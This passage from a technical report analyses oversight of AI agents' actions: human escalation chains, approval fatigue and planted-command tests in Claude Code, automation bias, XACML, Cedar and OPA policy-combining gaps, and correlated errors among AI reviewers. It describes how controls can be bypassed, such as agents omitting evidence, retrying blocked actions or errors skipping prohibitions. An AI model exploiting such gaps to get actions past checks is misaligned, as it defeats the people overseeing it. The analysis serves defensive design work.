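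The enforcing program then freezes the agent's session. It refuses every change the agent requests, even one that the policies would normally allow, but the agent can still read data and make plans. This stops the agent from deleting the directory in small pieces while the owner decides. But anyone who can trigger the procedure can also halt work, so Sato requires limits on how often an agent can trigger it.

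The request goes to the first person on an ordered list. If that person does not answer in time, the request normally goes to the next person. If the message cannot be delivered, it moves on immediately. One valid answer is enough to decide the request, so the chain provides substitutes rather than second opinions. It does not amount to the two-person confirmation in Article 14(5), although Sato presents the mechanism as a technical specification for Article 14.

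The person can give six main answers.

| Answer | Effect |
|---|---|
| Approve | The action runs if the written policies also permit it |
| Approve with constraints | The same, with added conditions such as a time window |
| Redirect | The agent may take a different action, which the person names |
| Terminate | The agent's session ends and it loses its authority to act |
| Defer | The person gets more time, once |
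| Approve with payment | The agent gets a larger budget, for requests about resources only |

None of these is a plain refusal. Sato adds a "deny" answer for requests to clarify or confirm an action, which could cover the backup deletion if the company has marked it as irreversible. Whether "deny" should remain a separate answer is unsettled.

The effort each answer takes could also influence the decision. Terminating a session requires a written reason, including a safety basis, but approving an action usually doesn't, except in areas such as medicine, aviation and nuclear power. Approving is therefore usually less work for a person in a hurry. The software checks that a required reason is present but not whether it makes sense.

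If everyone on the list fails to answer, the system must either suspend the object under review or end the session. But an organisation can configure some requests to pass automatically when one person's time to answer runs out. Sato rules this out for high-value actions and for anything that a written policy sent to a person. The policies must also permit any action that passes this way. Requests with this setting do not have a human-required rule in the strict sense.

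### When no person is available

*HITL Client* documents the part of the SW4RM agent protocol that asks a human operator for a decision. An organisation that runs SW4RM without this component must choose a fallback. SW4RM can either refuse the operation, which is recommended for security-sensitive systems, or decide automatically when scores pass a threshold that the organisation sets.

A similar choice arises when the component exists but is down. If a negotiation between agents times out and no person can be reached, the system can abort, extend the deadline and try again, or accept the highest-scoring proposal if its score is high enough. The record must show which fallback the system used.

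If a system decides by score when the human component is offline, a human-required rule becomes a vote among machines again. This happens when the rule is most needed, since one of the listed reasons for asking a person is that the agents are deadlocked. In the previous section's example, the deletion averaged 0.675 even though security scored it zero. With an automatic threshold of 0.6, it would pass whenever the human component was offline, which gives an attacker a reason to take that component offline.

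The time limits also need care. SW4RM recommends detecting an unavailable component within five seconds, by methods that include response timeouts. That is reasonable for crashed software, but an implementation that applied the same limit to the operator's answer would treat an operator who took longer than five seconds to read the request as absent. One of the code samples sets a 20-second limit for a decision about changing a live system.

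### How often people catch a dangerous action

These procedures can ensure that a person answers, but not that the person notices a problem. The most direct evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which has traditionally asked users for permission before running many commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* took the 93% figure as a sign that human approval was not working as intended.

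A high approval rate alone does not prove that people review commands poorly, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if 99% were safe. A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see who stops it. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. An automated check by a model blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

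Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the rest of the table.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding the testers to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6% (bottom row), because they caught 6 of the 116 that it missed. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands the model missed were apparently harder for people too. Requiring two people would not have helped much either, since two independent reviewers who each miss 86.4% of dangerous commands would both miss 75% of them.

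Fatigue only partly explains why testers missed dangerous commands. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, so they missed most of them even when fresh. Many testers may not have understood the commands, or may not have expected a permission prompt to matter.

The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, and a developer working on a real database might be more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Data from real use support the experiment's result, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so differences in their work could explain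 some of the gap.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but points out that the automated check still misses 11% of the planted commands. Willison also wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that the check defeats prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a file or web page hijack the agent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

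Many users avoid permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62% had used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. A company that wants a human-required rule for its backups therefore has to enforce it where the developer cannot switch it off.

### When the machine gives bad advice

A person who reads every request can still make mistakes by trusting the machine's recommendation. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors trained in using AI diagnose six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors had a diagnostic accuracy of 73.3%, compared with 84.9%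 for the others.

Experience helps but does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

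The owner of the database would face the same pressure if the request were labelled "approved by four of five agents". Sato tries to limit this pressure by requiring neutral descriptions of the options, listed in random or alphabetical order. But the draft also lets the system mark one option as recommended, which brings the pressure back, and alphabetical order usually puts "approve" first.

### Breast-screening trials

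Breast screening shows that people and AI can work well together when the procedure gives each a clear job. European programmes commonly have two radiologists read every X-ray. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this double reading or to a procedure that used AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. On the riskier images, they could also see the software's marks to help them. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Hernström and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the trial, and a 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet* counts interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds.

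| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening in the AI group needed 44% fewer readings and found more cancers. The difference in interval cancers was small, but it met the trial's test that AI-supported reading was not meaningfully worse. In this report's terms, every examination had a human-required rule, and the risk score determined whether one or two people had to read it.

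MASAI shows that having a second person read every case is not always the best use of people's time. It did not measure how much the last remaining human reader contributes, because no group used AI alone.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) later tested a different way of combining AI and radiologists' judgments, in 463,094 women at 12 German screening sites. Radiologists using the AI system found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women for further tests. The study was not randomised, since radiologists chose whether to use the system for each examination, but the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups.

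When a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the system's safety net showed an alert prompting the radiologist to look again. Alerts appeared in 3,959 examinations, about 1.5% of those in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 19 alerts. Because the radiologists had formed their own opinion before the alert appeared, they were less likely to have simply copied the AI's answer.

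Radiologists are trained specialists who look for one kind of danger in a standard image. A database owner may have to judge an unfamiliar command in the middle of other work, so the results probably do not apply to database owners unless the company makes this task more like the radiologist's.

### Accountability or a signature

Supporters of human-required rules argue that someone must answer for a serious action, and that only a person can, because a language model cannot lose its job or appear in court. A person may also know something that is in none of the agents' files, for example that auditors need last month's restore points on Tuesday. And if all the agents misread the same directory name, a person who checks it independently may still catch the mistake.

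Critics reply that the rule often produces only a signature and someone to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a person can be held responsible for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system. The law could encourage this, since IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if the technology causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the instructions. It also reports that oversight is not meant to be a catchall and depends on the person having enough "AI literacy, training and authority". An engineer who has two seconds for each of 50 prompts has the authority to refuse them but too little time to use it well.

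The evidence supports the critics when people face a stream of routine prompts, but much less when trained people make a limited number of decisions with good information. Accountability should depend on the same distinction. If a company knows that its reviewers catch one in seven planted commands but keeps relying on them, and an engineer then approves a command that deletes a database, the managers who kept the procedure are more responsible for the loss than the engineer.

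Sato's draft records who approved an action and why, but leaves the distinction between "genuine and nominal oversight" to a later document. Records can establish who answered, but an organisation has to test its reviewers to find out whether they used any judgement.

### Fewer and better-chosen prompts

Asking people to review every request wastes most of their attention. In the earlier example of 10,000 requests, a panel that needed four approvals out of five let through about 9,094 safe requests and, on average, 0.67 unsafe ones. If a person also had to review each of these and caught 13.6% of the unsafe ones, the company would need about 9,095 human decisions to prevent an average of 0.09 unsafe actions.

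An automated check can reduce the number of prompts a person has to review. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous and that a person reviews only those the check blocks. The person would see about 48 requests, of which about 8 would be dangerous. That is one in six, compared with one in a thousand if the person reviewed every action, so the person would have much more reason to pay attention to each request.

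The other two dangerous actions would never reach a person, so the most harmful operations also need a fixed trigger. Any deletion on a backup volume should go to the owner, even if the check rates it as safe, and such deletions should be rare enough for the owner to examine each one.

In Claude Code, by contrast, when the check blocks a command, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task, and the system returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This reduces interruptions but also gives the agent several attempts at getting a similar action past the check.

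What people review may matter as much as how often they review it. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. A plan to free disk space by deleting old backups is easier to understand than a single command in the middle of the job. But users may reject plans because they prefer another approach, so the figure does not show that they notice dangers. Approval of a plan also doesn't cover commands that depart from it.

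Sato's remedy for fatigue uses a score from 0 to 1 that combines how fast someone answers, how varied the answers are, how often they give reasons, how long they have been working and signs of emotional strain. If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in under ten seconds each, the system blocks further approvals from that person for 30 minutes by default.

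The score would miss some obvious cases of careless approval. Someone who approves everything within three seconds would get no credit for speed and, after ten identical answers, none for variety. But early in a session, they would still score 0.55 with the default weights if they showed no signs of strain and pasted in a stock reason whenever the system recommended one. The score also does not distinguish careless approvals from quick, correct answers to easy requests.

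### Planted test cases

Planting requests with known answers measures attention more directly. Airport security has long used software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags, which tests the screeners and gives them something to find. People are worse at spotting things they rarely see. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that observers missed 7% of targets when targets appeared in half of the images and 30% when they appeared in 1%.

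A company could likewise plant test action requests, as Anthropic's experiment did, as long as approving one never runs anything dangerous. Reviewers should learn the result immediately, and the planted requests should vary so that people don't just learn to recognise the tests. Anthropic's study measured how many dangerous commands people missed but did not test whether regular planting makes them miss fewer.

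Measuring one reviewer's catch rate takes many tests. A reviewer who catches all of 5 planted requests could still have a true catch rate as low as 55%, at 95% confidence. After 20 out of 20, the lower limit is 86%. If one request in 50 is a test, 20 tests require 1,000 requests, which is practical for a team that reviews routine changes all day. The owner of the backup volume may see only a few deletion requests a year, so an occasional drill is more realistic. In the drill, the owner receives a full request to delete a directory that the database needs, with the evidence somewhere in the file, and has as long to answer as in a real case.

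## Combining several rules and written policies

Written policies are reviewers too. A policy engine, a program that checks each request against rules people wrote in advance, can approve or object just as an agent can. Different teams usually write the policies, so they can conflict. Suppose the company with the full backup volume has three:

- The storage team permits deleting files from any volume that is more than 90% full.
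- The database team forbids deleting restore points that a live database needs.
- The finance team sets limits on payments.

The storage policy permits the deletion because the volume is 95% full, but the database policy denies it because the directory holds restore points. The finance policy does not cover it.

### XACML's combining algorithms

An XACML policy can give four results: permit, deny, "not applicable" if it does not cover the request, or "indeterminate" if an error stops the engine from evaluating it. A combining algorithm then reduces the results of all the policies to one. OASIS, the standards body that publishes XACML, defines six main algorithms in version 3.0. The table applies them to the three policies in the order listed above. In the "error" column, the engine cannot reach the backup catalogue, so the database policy is indeterminate. In the last column, no policy covers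 the request.

| Algorithm | How it works | Conflict | Error | No policy applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | Any deny wins | Deny | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
| Permit-overrides | Any permit wins | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| First-applicable | The first policy that applies decides | Permit | Permit | Not applicable |
| Only-one-applicable | Two applicable policies are an error | Indeterminate | Indeterminate | Not applicable |
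| Deny-unless-permit | Permit if any policy permits, otherwise deny | Permit | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny if any policy denies, otherwise permit | Deny | Permit | Permit |

The names of the last two are misleading. Deny-unless-permit lets a single permit outweigh any number of denials, although its name sounds strict. Under permit-unless-deny, the database team's objection prevails, but the rule also permits everything that nobody thought to forbid, and it ignores errors.

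The result of first-applicable depends on the order of policies in the file. If someone moved the database policy to the top, the deletion would fail. Under only-one-applicable, the result is permit if the storage policy alone applies, but indeterminate if a second policy also permits the deletion. An additional permit can therefore stop an action, which breaks monotonicity. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft successor to XACML, drops only-one-applicable and keeps the other five algorithms.

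Deny-overrides and permit-overrides handle errors more precisely than the rest because the engine records what the failed policy could have returned. Under deny-overrides, an error in a policy that could only have permitted the deletion does not affect the result if another policy permits it, but an error in a policy that could have denied it turns a permit into indeterminate.

The enforcement point then acts on that result. OASIS describes a deny-biased enforcement point, which allows a request only if the result is "permit", and a permit-biased one, which refuses a request only if the result is "deny". For a third type, called basic, the standard doesn't define the response to "indeterminate" or "not applicable". A company that chooses deny-overrides for safety could still lose its restore points during a catalogue outage if its enforcement point is permit-biased.

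None of XACML's four results means "ask a person", but a policy can attach an obligation to a permit. An obligation is a task, and the enforcement point must either carry it out or refuse the request. An obligation to get the owner's approval would be one way to write a human-required rule.

### When a prohibition fails in Cedar and Open Policy Agent

Cedar is a newer policy language from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, which also uses it to control what AI agents may do on its AgentCore platform. Its rule for resolving conflicts is fixed. *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that any matching "forbid" policy denies the request, a matching "permit" policy allows it if nothing forbids it, and a request that matches no policy is denied. The storage and database policies therefore produce a denial regardless of their order.

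Errors are the weak point because, according to Cedar's documentation, the engine skips any policy that raises one. Suppose the database policy checks a field that records whether a live database uses the directory, and that field is missing. The engine then skips the prohibition, the storage team's permit still applies, and the deletion goes ahead.

The designers considered denying every request that triggers an error, but decided against it because an application that worked with 100 policies could start refusing everything when someone added a faulty 101st. That concern is reasonable for a photo-sharing site, but with backups, wrongly refusing a deletion usually does less harm than wrongly allowing one. The engine reports which policies failed, so the enforcement point can refuse a deletion if any of them is a prohibition. The database team could also rewrite its prohibition as a condition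 for permission, so that a missing field would make the permission fail. This works only if no broader permission, such as the storage team's, covers the same deletion.

Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used policy engine, has no built-in rule for resolving conflicts. In its language, Rego, the words "allow" and "deny" have no special meaning, and OPA's *Frequently Asked Questions* shows how a policy author can make either one take precedence. A common pattern permits a request if "allow" is true and "deny" is not. The author can also require that several teams' policies all allow a request, or count how many do.

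The common pattern has the same weakness as Cedar. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* explains that when a built-in function fails, its result is "undefined", which usually counts as false, and evaluation continues. If a function fails inside the database team's "deny" rule, "deny" is not true, so the deletion passes. A strict setting stops evaluation when one fails, but whoever calls the engine has to turn it on.

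A similar mistake can occur in XACML. By default, it treats a missing field as an empty set of values, so a policy that must match a value in that field does not apply. Even deny-overrides would then return permit. XACML returns an error only if the policy's author has marked the field as required.

### Counting policies as votes

XACML's standard algorithms cannot directly express a rule such as "four of these five policies must permit". *Access Control Policy Combining* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2009) addresses this problem. Policy languages at the time had no formal way to define a new combining algorithm. Researchers had proposed algebras, but these did not handle errors and could not express rules that consider all the policies together. The paper's examples of such rules are a weak majority, in which more policies permit than deny, and a strong majority, in which more than half of all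 the policies permit.

Li and colleagues designed a small language for writing combining algorithms and added it to an existing XACML engine. The language is based on automata, which can handle rules that depend on order, and linear constraints, which are inequalities between counts. For example, a weak majority requires more permits than denials. An engine that supports the language can run any algorithm written in it, so a new voting rule does not require a new engine.

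A designer without such a language can build a threshold by nesting the standard algorithms. To require four permits out of five, the designer lists the five possible groups of four policies, combines the policies in each group with deny-overrides, and then combines the five results with permit-overrides. Game theory calls these groups minimal winning coalitions. The method soon becomes impractical as the number of policies grows, since requiring ten permits out of twenty would take 184,756 groups.

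XACML's deny-overrides algorithm can also permit an action when a required reviewer is silent. Suppose the five reviewers in the running example return XACML results, and the engine records the silent recovery agent as "not applicable". The group of planning, cost, reliability and recovery then has three permits and no denial, so deny-overrides permits the deletion, even though the rule was meant to require four approvals. Wrapping each reviewer in deny-unless-permit fixes this by turning silence into a denial.

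The ACAL draft still has no voting algorithm, although users can define their own. It also removes "combiner parameters", which passed settings to an algorithm and could have held a weight for each policy.

### A formula for vetoes, thresholds and escalation

He and Yu's formula in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* rejects a request if any reviewer with a veto rejects it or if at least *r* reviewers do. Otherwise, it approves the request if at least *k* reviewers approve, and escalates it if fewer do. Written policies count as reviewers. Two of the prototype's seven reviewers apply written policies, two check dependencies and the current state of the system, one assesses risk, one simulates the change, and one consults a person.

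The sum of the two thresholds determines how often the rule escalates. With *n* reviewers and no vetoes, there are three cases:

- If *k* + *r* is at most *n*, a request can meet both thresholds. With *k* = 3 and *r* = 2, three approvals and two rejections do so, and the request fails only because the formula checks rejections first.
- If *k* + *r* equals *n* + 1, the rule escalates only when somebody abstains. With *k* = 4 and *r* = 2, the 243 possible sets of verdicts from five reviewers lead to 11 approvals, 131 rejections and 101 escalations, and every escalation involves an abstention.
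- If *k* + *r* is larger still, some split votes also escalate. With *k* = 4 and *r* = 3, a three-to-two vote goes to a person.

An organisation that wants people to settle close votes must therefore choose the third case, which it could easily miss if it sets each threshold separately.

He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 simulated requests, 2,400 of them unsafe. The full system blocked or escalated every unsafe request. A check against written policies alone let 336 of them (14%) through because its information was out of date or left out a dependency. The researchers chose the types of failure in advance and built a system to handle them, so the perfect score shows only that the software applied its rules correctly. The 14% is more useful because it shows how a harmful action can pass a correct policy when nobody checks the facts the policy relies on.

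### Deny, then review, then allow

*VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a control layer for AI agents that combines rules using a fixed order of precedence. The layer denies an action if any matching rule denies it. Otherwise, it sends the action to a person if a matching rule calls for review, required evidence is missing, or no rule matches. It allows all other actions.

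Like He and Yu's formula, this order puts objections first, but it requires much less support for approval. One matching "allow" rule is enough if the evidence is complete and no other rule objects.

It also sends unknown actions to a person, while Cedar denies them. This suits agents that often try new things, provided the person has time to review the requests. The person should also be told why each request was sent. *A Simple and Expressive Semantic Framework for Policy Composition in Access Control* (2007) gives "conflict" and "unspecified" separate values, which would help here because a conflict requires someone to choose between two policies, whereas an unspecified case may need a new one.

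On a benchmark of 60,000 synthetic cases, VeriWeave allowed no action that it should have stopped. Removing parts of the design caused it to approve some actions wrongly.

| Part removed | Wrongly allowed |
|---|---|
| Evidence requirements | 28.7% |
| Precedence of deny | 21.2% |
| Review of unknown actions | 12.8% |
| Human review rules | 8.9% |

The benchmark's correct answers follow the same logic as the system, as Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge, so the zero was almost guaranteed. The percentages mostly reflect how many cases of each kind the benchmark contains.

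A second test used 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law. Two people labelled the scenarios independently and agreed on every label. VeriWeave again allowed nothing it should have stopped, but it sent for review 30 of the 80 actions that the people would have allowed. OPA and Cedar got the same scores with equivalent policies, so the excess caution came from the policies, not the engines. The language model Gemma 4 31B agreed with the people on 146 of the 150 scenarios and also made no wrong approvals. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend writing more specific policies while keeping the order of precedence.

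They also argue that removing evidence can never create a new approval, so an agent would gain nothing by hiding unfavourable facts. This is doubtful, because the system also checks for contradictions. If the database agent submits a record that the directory is unused, and a failed test restore contradicts it, the request should go to review. If the agent leaves out the test restore, nothing contradicts the record and the deletion could pass. The organisation should therefore collect the evidence itself.

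### A gap in SW4RM's automatic approval

SW4RM's *Advanced Patterns* describes a composite rule based on scores. Each reviewer gives a score from 0 to 10, a confidence from 0 to 1, and a pass or fail. By default, the coordinator should approve a proposal automatically if all four of these conditions hold:

- The average score, weighted by confidence, is at least 7.
- The average confidence is at least 0.7.
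- At least 80% of the reviewers pass the proposal.
- The standard deviation of the scores, a measure of disagreement, is at most 2.

It must escalate to a person if any one of four triggers applies:

- A reviewer's confidence is below 0.3.
- The standard deviation is above 3.
- A reviewer asks for escalation.
- Time runs out before enough votes arrive.

The two lists can overlap. If four reviewers have a confidence of 0.9 and the fifth has 0.2, the average is 0.76, which is high enough for approval, but the fifth reviewer's low score triggers escalation. Escalation takes precedence because the documentation uses "must" for escalation and only "should" for approval.

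The lists also leave a gap. Suppose all five reviewers answer with a confidence of 0.9, and only security fails the deletion.

| Score from each of the other four | Security's score | Average | Standard deviation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 1.6 | Approve |
| 10 | 4 | 8.8 | 2.4 | Not specified |
| 10 | 2 | 8.4 | 3.2 | Escalate |

In the second row, the disagreement is too large for automatic approval but too small to force escalation. A proposal with an average score of 6 and little disagreement also qualifies for neither. SW4RM has a third outcome, returning the proposal to the requesting agent for revision, but the documentation does not specify when to use it. Two implementations could therefore both follow the documentation and treat the same deletion differently.

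The first two rows also show that the rule is not monotone. Security's verdict is the same in both, and the other four reviewers support the deletion more strongly in the second, yet only the first is approved automatically. A reviewer who wants the deletion to pass would do better to score it 8 than 10. Requiring a minimum score from every reviewer would also catch serious objections, without penalising strong support.

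In the first row, the deletion passes even though the security reviewer failed it. To stop it, security has to request escalation. Any reviewer can do this, so the request works like a veto that a person can override.

### Who can override whom

Suppose the security agent vetoes the deletion, but all the other agents approve it and the database owner is willing to approve it. The outcome depends on how the rule combines the veto with the owner's answer.

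| Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Check the veto first, and reject if there is one | Rejected, without asking the owner |
| Check the owner's answer first, and approve if it is yes | Approved, whatever security says |
| Require both the owner's approval and no veto | Rejected |
| Send vetoed requests to the owner, whose answer is final | Approved, after the owner has seen the objection |

The first two rules contain the same two checks in a different order, so a programmer who swapped the checks to save time would change who has the final say over the company's backups. Under the third rule, the order does not affect the outcome, but checking the veto first saves the owner from reviewing a request that cannot pass.

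The person who answers last doesn't always make the final decision. In Sato's escalation procedure, a person answers after the agents get stuck, but an approved action still runs only if the written policies permit it. In VeriWeave, prohibitions also take priority over people, because a denied action never reaches review. If a prohibition is a mistake, someone has to change the policy, which also affects every later request.

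In He and Yu's prototype, the evaluator that consults a person and the two that check dependencies can each veto changes to protected resources. The person can therefore block a change but cannot override a dependency check. The formula also doesn't require the person's approval. If the person abstains, four approvals from the other six evaluators can be enough, so an organisation that wants a human-required rule has to add it separately. For emergencies, He and Yu recommend a separate policy that has its own approval requirements but still limits the agent's permission and records what happened.

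The fourth rule in the table seems best for the backup volume, because the owner knows more than the agents and sees the objection before deciding. For an action the law forbids, the veto should come first, because the owner has no authority to permit it.

### Testing a combined rule

Errors like these are hard to see in the text of a rule, but a short program can find them easily. If five agents and the owner can each approve, reject or abstain, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible sets of verdicts. The program can run the rule on all of them and list any that no branch covers. To check monotonicity, it can raise one verdict at a time by one step and confirm that the outcome never gets worse, which takes 2,916 comparisons.

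The program should also treat an error as a fourth possible answer, which brings the number of sets to 4,096. If replacing a rejection with an error changes the outcome to approval, a crash or a missing field could remove an objection. Cedar's default, permit-unless-deny and the common OPA pattern all fail this test. A threshold that counts only rejections can fail it too, so the designer has to decide which errors should escalate.

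Rules that use scores have too many possible inputs to test one by one, so checking them requires either sampling or a proof. AWS used automated reasoning to prove that Cedar denies by default, that a prohibition always overrides a permission, and that the order of the policies never matters. The proof covers the engine, but each company still has to test the policies it writes.

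## When AI reviewers make the same mistakes

A combined rule can pass all these tests and still allow the deletion, because the test program checks only what the rule does with the verdicts. If all five agents take "active" to mean backups in progress, the rule receives five honest approvals and correctly allows a deletion that destroys the restore points.

The low error rates calculated earlier for panels of five depend on reviewers making mistakes independently. A fairly small amount of shared judgement removes most of the reduction in errors that a panel provides.

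### What a shared judgement costs

Suppose each reviewer wrongly approves an unsafe action with probability *p*. With probability *c*, all the reviewers make the same judgement, so they are either all right or all wrong. The rest of the time, they err independently. If the rule needs all *n* approvals, an unsafe action passes with probability

$$P(\text{false approval}) = c\,p + (1-c)\,p^{\,n}$$

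With an error rate of 20%, *c* = 0.25 and five reviewers, the first term is 5% and the second is 0.02%. The panel therefore approves about one unsafe action in 20, compared with one in 3,000 if the reviewers were independent.

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. A panel of a hundred that required unanimous approval would still approve 5% of unsafe actions, because no number of reviewers can push the rate below *c* × *p*. Adding a check that does not depend on the reviewers' shared judgement can lower the rate further. If the company also tried to restore the database without the directory, and this test caught nine out of ten unsafe deletions regardless of what the reviewers thought, the rate would fall from 5% to 0.5%.

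The table applies the same assumptions to lower thresholds. As before, each reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of safe actions.

| Approvals needed | False approvals, independent | False approvals, *c* = 0.25 | False rejections, independent | False rejections, *c* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.67% | 5.5% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 5.0% | 41% | 33% |

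Requiring five approvals instead of four now lowers false approvals by only half a percentage point, and it still blocks a third of safe actions. The threshold makes no difference when all the reviewers share one judgement, so every threshold is less useful than it seemed.

In this model, *c* is also the correlation between any two reviewers' errors, the figure most studies report. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the reviewers always fail together. The model is a simplification, because some pairs of real reviewers share more mistakes than others.

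### Programs written independently

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI reviewers existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Their instructors told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs.

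Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others was right on more than 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. To check whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot about 180 degrees. Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

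*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Of 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, 48 produced programs that passed the initial tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake was to draw the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several coding tools.

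Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, whose 10,469 failures were more than half of the total for all 48. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed mistakes that only one program in a group made, but not those that most of the group shared. It is therefore useful to an organisation that can't tell in advance which of its programs is the bad one.

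### How often language models fail together

Language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% of the time on another, compared with 33% and 13% for random guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Replacing weak reviewers with strong ones may therefore reduce errors but make the remaining ones more correlated.

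These percentages do not show how often two models are wrong on the same question. That rate matters more for a panel that can only approve or reject, because two reviewers who are both wrong always give the same answer.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this directly. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The average correlation *ρ* between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

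$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

A panel of judges with this correlation is never worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent votes, however many judges it has. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. A panel with only the best judge from each developer was worth 1.9 independent votes.

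Some of these shared errors may reflect ambiguous sentences, because the "correct" label was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. Ambiguity doesn't explain all of them, since the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. Nobody has shown that the correlation is the same for reviewers of deletions, but if it were, and each reviewer missed 20% of unsafe deletions, the simple model above would put the minimum false approval rate at about 8%.

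An average correlation also doesn't show how often all the reviewers are wrong at once. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20% of unsafe actions, and any two of them both miss 8%, which is a correlation of 0.25. If each pair's shared mistakes fall on different actions, all three are never wrong together, but all three miss 8% if those shared mistakes fall on the same actions. A rule that requires three approvals could therefore wrongly approve anywhere from zero to 8% of unsafe actions, even though the error rates and correlations are the same.

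*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and measures the gap between predicted and actual shared failures on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model fitted to the correlation between every pair of models predicted 2.3%. When every model is wrong, no vote on their answers can be right, so the highest accuracy any vote could reach was 94.8%.

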